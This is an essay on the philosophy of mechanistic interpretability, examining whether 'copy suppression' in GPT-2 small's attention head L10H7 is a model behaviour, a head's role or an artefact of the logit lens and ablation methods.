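The 2023 preprint by McDougall and colleagues has "an Attention Head" in its title, and its abstract describes "a single attention head" with one main role, which they call copy suppression. The 2024 title instead has "a Motif in Language Model Attention Heads". The new abstract presents copy suppression as an algorithm that attention heads in large language models implement, and L10H7 is now the example that shows its importance.

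Both versions make the same central claim, that copy suppression makes up at least 76.9% of L10H7's role. But in the published paper the term refers to a type that other heads can belong to, and a researcher can be wrong about whether they do. The published paper also gives more prominence to other models. Its applications section opens by comparing heads across models, whereas the corresponding section of the preprint covered only self-repair.

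The evidence from other models fits the wider claim less well than the narrower one. The paper's glossary defines copy suppression as a three-step mechanism, but the paper also states that the behaviour is not understood mechanistically in the larger models. Heads in those models were selected by how much they lower certain logits, so nobody yet knows whether they do copy suppression as the glossary defines it.

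More of these heads would meet the looser definition in the new abstract. It requires that earlier components predict a token, that the token already appears in the context, and that later heads suppress the prediction. It doesn't require the head to attend back to the token, so a head that lowered "love" in some other way would also qualify. The abstract also states that the algorithm reduces loss, which the paper reports measuring for L10H7 but not for the heads in Llama-2.

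McDougall and colleagues call copy suppression an algorithm, a mechanism, a behaviour and the main role of a head, and their abstract mentions "copy suppression phenomena". Researchers often use such words loosely, but here they amount to at least three different claims about what was discovered. McDougall and colleagues do not present these claims as alternatives or choose between them.

### A behaviour of the model

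One claim is that GPT-2 small repeats words from the context less readily than its earlier layers would. There is good evidence for this, because the effects reach the model's output. Without L10H7, the model ends the proverb with "love and love", and on Ortu and colleagues' prompts it repeated the false word even more often without the two negative heads.

The claim that the model as a whole suppresses copies also doesn't depend on which head does it, and could be true even if no single head did much of it. L11H10 makes up for some of the loss of L10H7, and larger models may spread suppression over many heads.

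However, the experiments measured what the heads contribute, not what the model does overall. Other heads in the last two layers copy words from the context, including the name mover L10H0 and most of the backup heads. Suppose the logit of "love" is 3 before layer 10, the late copying heads add 2, L10H7 subtracts 1 and no other token's logit changes. The final logit is 4, so the model predicts "love" more strongly than its earlier layers did, even though L10H7 suppressed a copy.

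To support the claim about the model, a researcher could compare, on ordinary text, the probability just before layer 10 of words already in the context with their final probability. McDougall and colleagues don't report this comparison, or how often GPT-2 small wrongly repeats a word with and without the head, which would be simple to count. Mechanistic Validity's case study praises them for measuring an "over-copying rate" and says that ablation causes this one kind of error without general damage. But across ordinary text, McDougall and colleagues measure changes in loss and KL divergence, and their evidence about actual repetitions consists of examples.

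### What an outside observer could see

Copy suppression could not be discovered from the predictions of a single version of GPT-2 small alone. McDougall and colleagues do not make this argument, but it follows from the residual stream being a sum. Two models could both give "love" a final logit of 2. In one, the earlier layers give it a logit of 4 and a later head subtracts 2. In the other, the earlier layers give it a logit of 2 and the later head adds nothing. If the final logits matched in this way on every text, the two models would always make the same predictions, but only the first would suppress copies.

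An outside observer would therefore need something to compare the model with, such as people. In *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, Vaidya, Turek and Huth collected human predictions of the next word for five texts that they made by repeating passages. GPT-2's predictions agreed closely with people's the first time a passage appeared, but the two quickly diverged once memory of the passage began to matter. The researchers could detect this unusual response to repetition without examining the model's internals, but they had to examine them to find the cause. They traced it to specific heads in a middle layer, not to a late head like L10H7.

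Copy suppression could also be compared across models of different sizes. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse. According to *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners*, it closed in October 2022, a year before the copy suppression preprint, and attracted over 80 submissions. Tomasz Korbak, whom *Inverse Scaling* (2023) lists among the winning entrants, wrote a post about repetition suppression in March 2023. He later remarked that copy suppression reminded him a bit of his contest entry.

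The contest judged entries by how performance changes with model size, which can't identify copy suppression. If larger models were worse at avoiding repetition, the cause could be weaker copy suppression heads, which McDougall and colleagues found in larger models. It could equally be stronger copying heads with the same amount of suppression.

The most promising comparison is between a model and its own earlier versions. Dahiya and Blondin studied a dip during training, when models choose the right name less often than chance. Guessing would be right half the time, so something is pulling the models towards the wrong name. Both the dip and the later recovery are visible in the output.

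Weaker copying could also explain the recovery, so the researchers searched for heads that suppressed copies at the end of training and then traced them back through earlier versions of the model. They counted a head only if it lowered the model's support for the repeated name on two separate sets of examples. They found 15 such heads in one model with 160 million parameters and 14 in another. As a group, these heads became strongly helpful later in training, whereas the copying heads were already harmful during the dip.

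These results give some support to the claim about the whole model, because its behaviour changes along with the suppression inside it. But Dahiya and Blondin selected the heads by their effect on names, so we can't assume that all 15 follow the three steps of copy suppression.

Outward behaviour can also give a misleading idea of its mechanism. People mostly notice language models repeating themselves too much, sometimes in a loop. Researchers have usually treated this as one phenomenon, but Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, argue that distinct mechanisms can produce it. Models can also repeat too little. When a user asks a model to repeat a single word, it often drifts into unrelated text. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, link this failure to attention sinks, which are first tokens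 that receive an unusually large share of attention, although a reader who knows about copy suppression might suspect that heads like L10H7 are suppressing copying too strongly.

The first claim is therefore plausible but unproven. If true, it describes a relation between the model's output and its internal states, which people don't usually call a model's behaviour.

### A role of one head

A second claim is that the team discovered what attention head L10H7 does. This is closest to what they say and what they measured, since the 76.9% is a share of that one head's effect on the predictions. The head's whole direct effect is small, lowering GPT-2 small's average loss by only about a third of one percent.

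Whether a head's activity can itself be a phenomenon depends partly on what phenomena are. Kaiser and Krickel (2016) argue in *The Metaphysics of Constitutive Mechanistic Phenomena* that such phenomena consist of an object and a process, event or state in which it is involved. They object that Craver describes phenomena as the activity of a system without making clear which system he means.

The same objection applies to copy suppression. If the object is GPT-2 small, the parts responsible include the components that first predict "love" as well as the heads that lower it. If the object is L10H7, the mechanism consists of the head's QK and OV circuits, and the early prediction of "love" only triggers it. Kaiser and Krickel allow an explanation to mention such a trigger, but they distinguish it from the parts that make up the process. The three-step definition of copy suppression doesn't make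 this distinction, since its first step, prior copying, happens in other parts of the model before L10H7 acts.

Kaiser and Krickel also distinguish explaining a process from explaining its result. A series of earlier causes explains why a cell contains a protein, but to explain how the cell makes proteins, we describe what its parts do during the process. L10H7 can appear in both kinds of explanation. Its output helps cause the low final probability of "love", and its activity is part of the process by which GPT-2 small arrives at a prediction. The head can be part of this process and still affect the whole model.

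The philosopher Robert Cummins argued in 1975 that a part's function is what it contributes to some ability of the system that contains it. On his account, the heart's function is to pump because pumping helps explain how the body circulates blood. Craver adds that a part's role depends on how it fits with the other parts.

On Cummins's account, L10H7 has no function in completing IOI sentences with "Mary", because it makes that answer less likely, but it does have a function in predicting ordinary text, where it lowers the loss on average. The head's weights are the same in both cases, and only the ability we choose to explain differs. This helps explain why the 2022 label, which described L10H7 by its negative effect on one task, was unsatisfactory.

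CSPA counts the head's influence on the predictions whether it helps or harms them, so the 76.9% measures a share of what the head does. It doesn't establish that the head has a role in Cummins's sense, which is a contribution to something.

Justin Garson's account is stricter. He argues that calling something a mechanism for a phenomenon usually implies that it serves a function. On this view, the heart contains a mechanism for pumping blood, but not one for making the sounds a doctor listens to. If functions depend on why a part exists, we can't yet say that L10H7 is a mechanism for suppressing copies. One theory from McDougall and colleagues is that a head like L10H7 first developed to stop each token from predicting itself. Suppressing a word from earlier in the text could then be a useful side effect.

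This uncertainty is only about what the head is for. The second claim depends only on the weaker sense of "role", meaning what the head does, and the evidence for that is good.

### A product of the method

The third, sceptical claim is that the pattern appears only because of how the researchers looked for it. The argument for this starts with the word "predict". When McDougall and colleagues say that the earlier layers predict "love", they are reporting a result from the logit lens, which applies the unembedding at a point where the model itself never does.

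The count on OpenWebText also depends on the choice of three cut-offs and of a sample selected by ablation, and the team's sense of what copy suppression looks like guided the design of CSPA. A sceptic could ask whether the method produced the result, as early sceptics asked whether staining produced the Golgi apparatus.

When the team made L10H7's attention depend only on the unembedding direction of each token, they recovered just 25% of the head's effect. The logit lens reads this direction, so the predictions it shows are only part of what attracts the head's attention. This is the best evidence for the sceptic's view that the description "a head that responds to predictions" may partly reflect the use of the logit lens.

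To judge how serious this is, we can compare the results that support copy suppression and ask what each one depends on.

| Evidence | What the result depends on | What it doesn't depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Count of cases on OpenWebText | Logit lens, ablation, three cut-offs | Prompts written for the purpose |
| OV and QK weights | Unembedding vectors, idealised inputs | Any text, ablation |
| Replacing the name movers' signal to the negative heads | IOI sentences, an intervention | Logit lens, cut-offs |
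| Strengthening attention to a false word | An intervention, heads chosen by their effect on logits | Logit lens in counting the answers |

No assumption appears in every row of the table. The weights show that the head is built to lower the logits of the tokens it attends to, and this finding doesn't depend on the choice of text. Replacing what the name movers send to the negative heads removes most of the negative heads' preference for "Mary", which is visible in the attention weights without the lens. The last result comes from other teams, who counted the words GPT-2 small produced, which can be observed directly.

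The four methods are not completely independent, because three of them involve either the unembedding or a selection that relied on it. The fourth uses only one kind of sentence. No single result establishes all three steps. But a pattern that existed only in the logit lens would be unlikely to also appear in the head's weights, its attention and the model's choice of words.

The sceptical claim is right about borderline cases. The number of cases that count as copy suppression depends on where researchers draw the line, and so does the 76.9% figure. But this doesn't show that copy suppression isn't real, since many real things, such as mountains, have no exact boundary.

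### Other descriptions of the same head

Even if the pattern is real, "copy suppression" may not be the best description of it. Mechanistic Validity's case study mentions two broader possibilities that the evidence doesn't fully exclude, "novelty detection" and "prediction correction". It doesn't develop either, so what follows is one way to make them specific enough to test. McDougall and colleagues raise a third when they ask whether L10H7 is a "calibration head".

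L10H7 responds mainly to words in the text that the model is predicting. A novelty detector would instead respond to any repeated word, whether or not the model is predicting it. In the head's QK weights, when the query represents the prediction of a word, the match with that word has a median rank of 1 among the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. When the query represents a position that contains the word, the median rank is between 65 and 79. Head 3.0, a duplicate token head, shows the opposite pattern, with a median rank of 2 when the query contains the word and about 1,900 when it represents a prediction. On ordinary text, almost all of L10H7's effect comes from the few context words that rank highest among the model's predictions.

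L10H7 lowers both right and wrong predictions and does not reliably distinguish between them, although the term "prediction correction" could suggest that it lowers only wrong ones. It harms almost as many completions as it helps, and it lowers the right name in every IOI sentence that works as intended. When researchers strengthened the two negative heads on prompts that contained true statements, the model gave fewer correct answers.

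"Correction" could also mean only that the head weakens predictions that tend to be too strong, which is close to calling it a calibration head. The entropy and calibration results give this reading some support, but it implies different behaviour from copy suppression in some cases. Suppose the earlier layers are far too confident that the next word is "peace", and neither "peace" nor any related word is in the context. A head that reduced overconfidence in general should lower "peace". Copy suppression implies that L10H7 should do little here, because it works by attending to an earlier word and making the model less likely to predict it. A researcher could test this by collecting many such cases from OpenWebText.

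Some existing results favour copy suppression. On IOI sentences, the model gives the right name an average probability of only 49%, although that name is always the answer by design. The model is therefore underconfident, and L10H7 makes it more so. On repeated random tokens, where the right continuation is also always a copy, the negative heads reduce its probability as well. In both cases, these heads act as copy suppression predicts and make calibration worse.

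Calibration is an average over ordinary text, so artificial sentences can't refute a claim about it. But this also means that "calibration" describes a benefit of the head's activity, and we can't use it to predict what the head will do on a given text. The two terms may also group heads differently. Head 8.10 stands out on the entropy and calibration measures, and McDougall and colleagues call it a negative head there, but they do not show that it suppresses copies, so it could be a calibration head without being a copy suppression head.

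"Copy suppression" is therefore a better name than "calibration" for what L10H7 does, though calibration may explain why the behaviour is useful. The team's own suggestion, "semantic copy suppression", is a stronger alternative. It keeps the three steps but covers a wider range of words, so that a head attending to "prisons" can suppress "prison". The evidence for it is strong for different forms of a word. Adopting it would change the description again, but only slightly.

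### What justified the new description

According to Colaço, an explanation justifies a new description of a phenomenon only if researchers can infer the phenomenon's characteristics from the explanation. L10H7 is a useful case for applying this condition because we can tell what researchers knew from the task circuit and what they learned later.

The 2022 study had shown that the two heads lower the logit of whichever name they attend to, which already gave some reason to doubt a description that referred to the right answer. But the study did not explain what draws the heads' attention to a name, and in none of its sentences would repetition be a mistake. Nobody could have inferred from it that the heads respond to predictions of words like "Adobe" or that they lower the average loss.

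The 2022 team's test on repeated random tokens justified dropping "name" from the label "negative name mover". The test showed how the heads behaved under new conditions, but it did not explain that behaviour. By the end of 2022, researchers had good reason to suspend judgement about the label but too little evidence to replace it.

The work on OpenWebText was the main justification for the replacement. In it, the researchers recorded the head's characteristic effect and the conditions in which it occurs, which Colaço says a description needs. On this account, the case supports him. The second team used the circuit to find where to look, but based their description on what they observed.

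The weights complicate this conclusion because they are part of the explanation of how L10H7 works and also allow researchers to infer its characteristics. If a head's QK circuit matches predicted words with the same words in the context, and its OV circuit lowers the predictions for whatever words it attends to, then copy suppression should follow. Colaço allows for this exception, which may be more common in neural networks than in biology because anyone can download all of GPT-2 small's weights, while neuroscientists rarely know every connection in a circuit.

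In this case the inference partly succeeded. The OV weights were a good guide to what the head writes on real text, but the QK weights left out much of what attracts its attention there. Although the researchers knew all the weights, they had to run the model on text to find out which of their inferences were right.

Colaço mainly asks whether finding two mechanisms means that researchers should split a phenomenon. McDougall and colleagues did the reverse. They merged two patterns, the suppression of the correct name in IOI and anti-induction, because they thought one algorithm produces both. Colaço's argument seems to apply to merging too, in that a shared mechanism is a reason to check whether two patterns have the same characteristics, which they might not. The two patterns passed this check in L10H7, but the results were mixed across other models, where some heads suppressed tokens only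 on ordinary text and others only on repeated sequences.

The 2023 work changed the account of what one attention head, L10H7, contributes to the IOI behaviour. The head lowers the logit of "Mary" by as much as before, but researchers now see this as one case of something it does on all kinds of text. The work did not change the description of the behaviour itself. GPT-2 small still completes the sentence with "Mary" under the same conditions, with an average lead of 3.56 logits over "John".

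This case differs from Bechtel and Richardson's example from genetics, where the effect itself changed from a visible trait to an enzyme. In the work on GPT-2 small, the closer parallel is the change in the question about the heads. McDougall and colleagues started by treating them as heads that oppose the right answer and ended by treating them as heads that oppose copies. On IOI sentences, the right answer is also the copied word.
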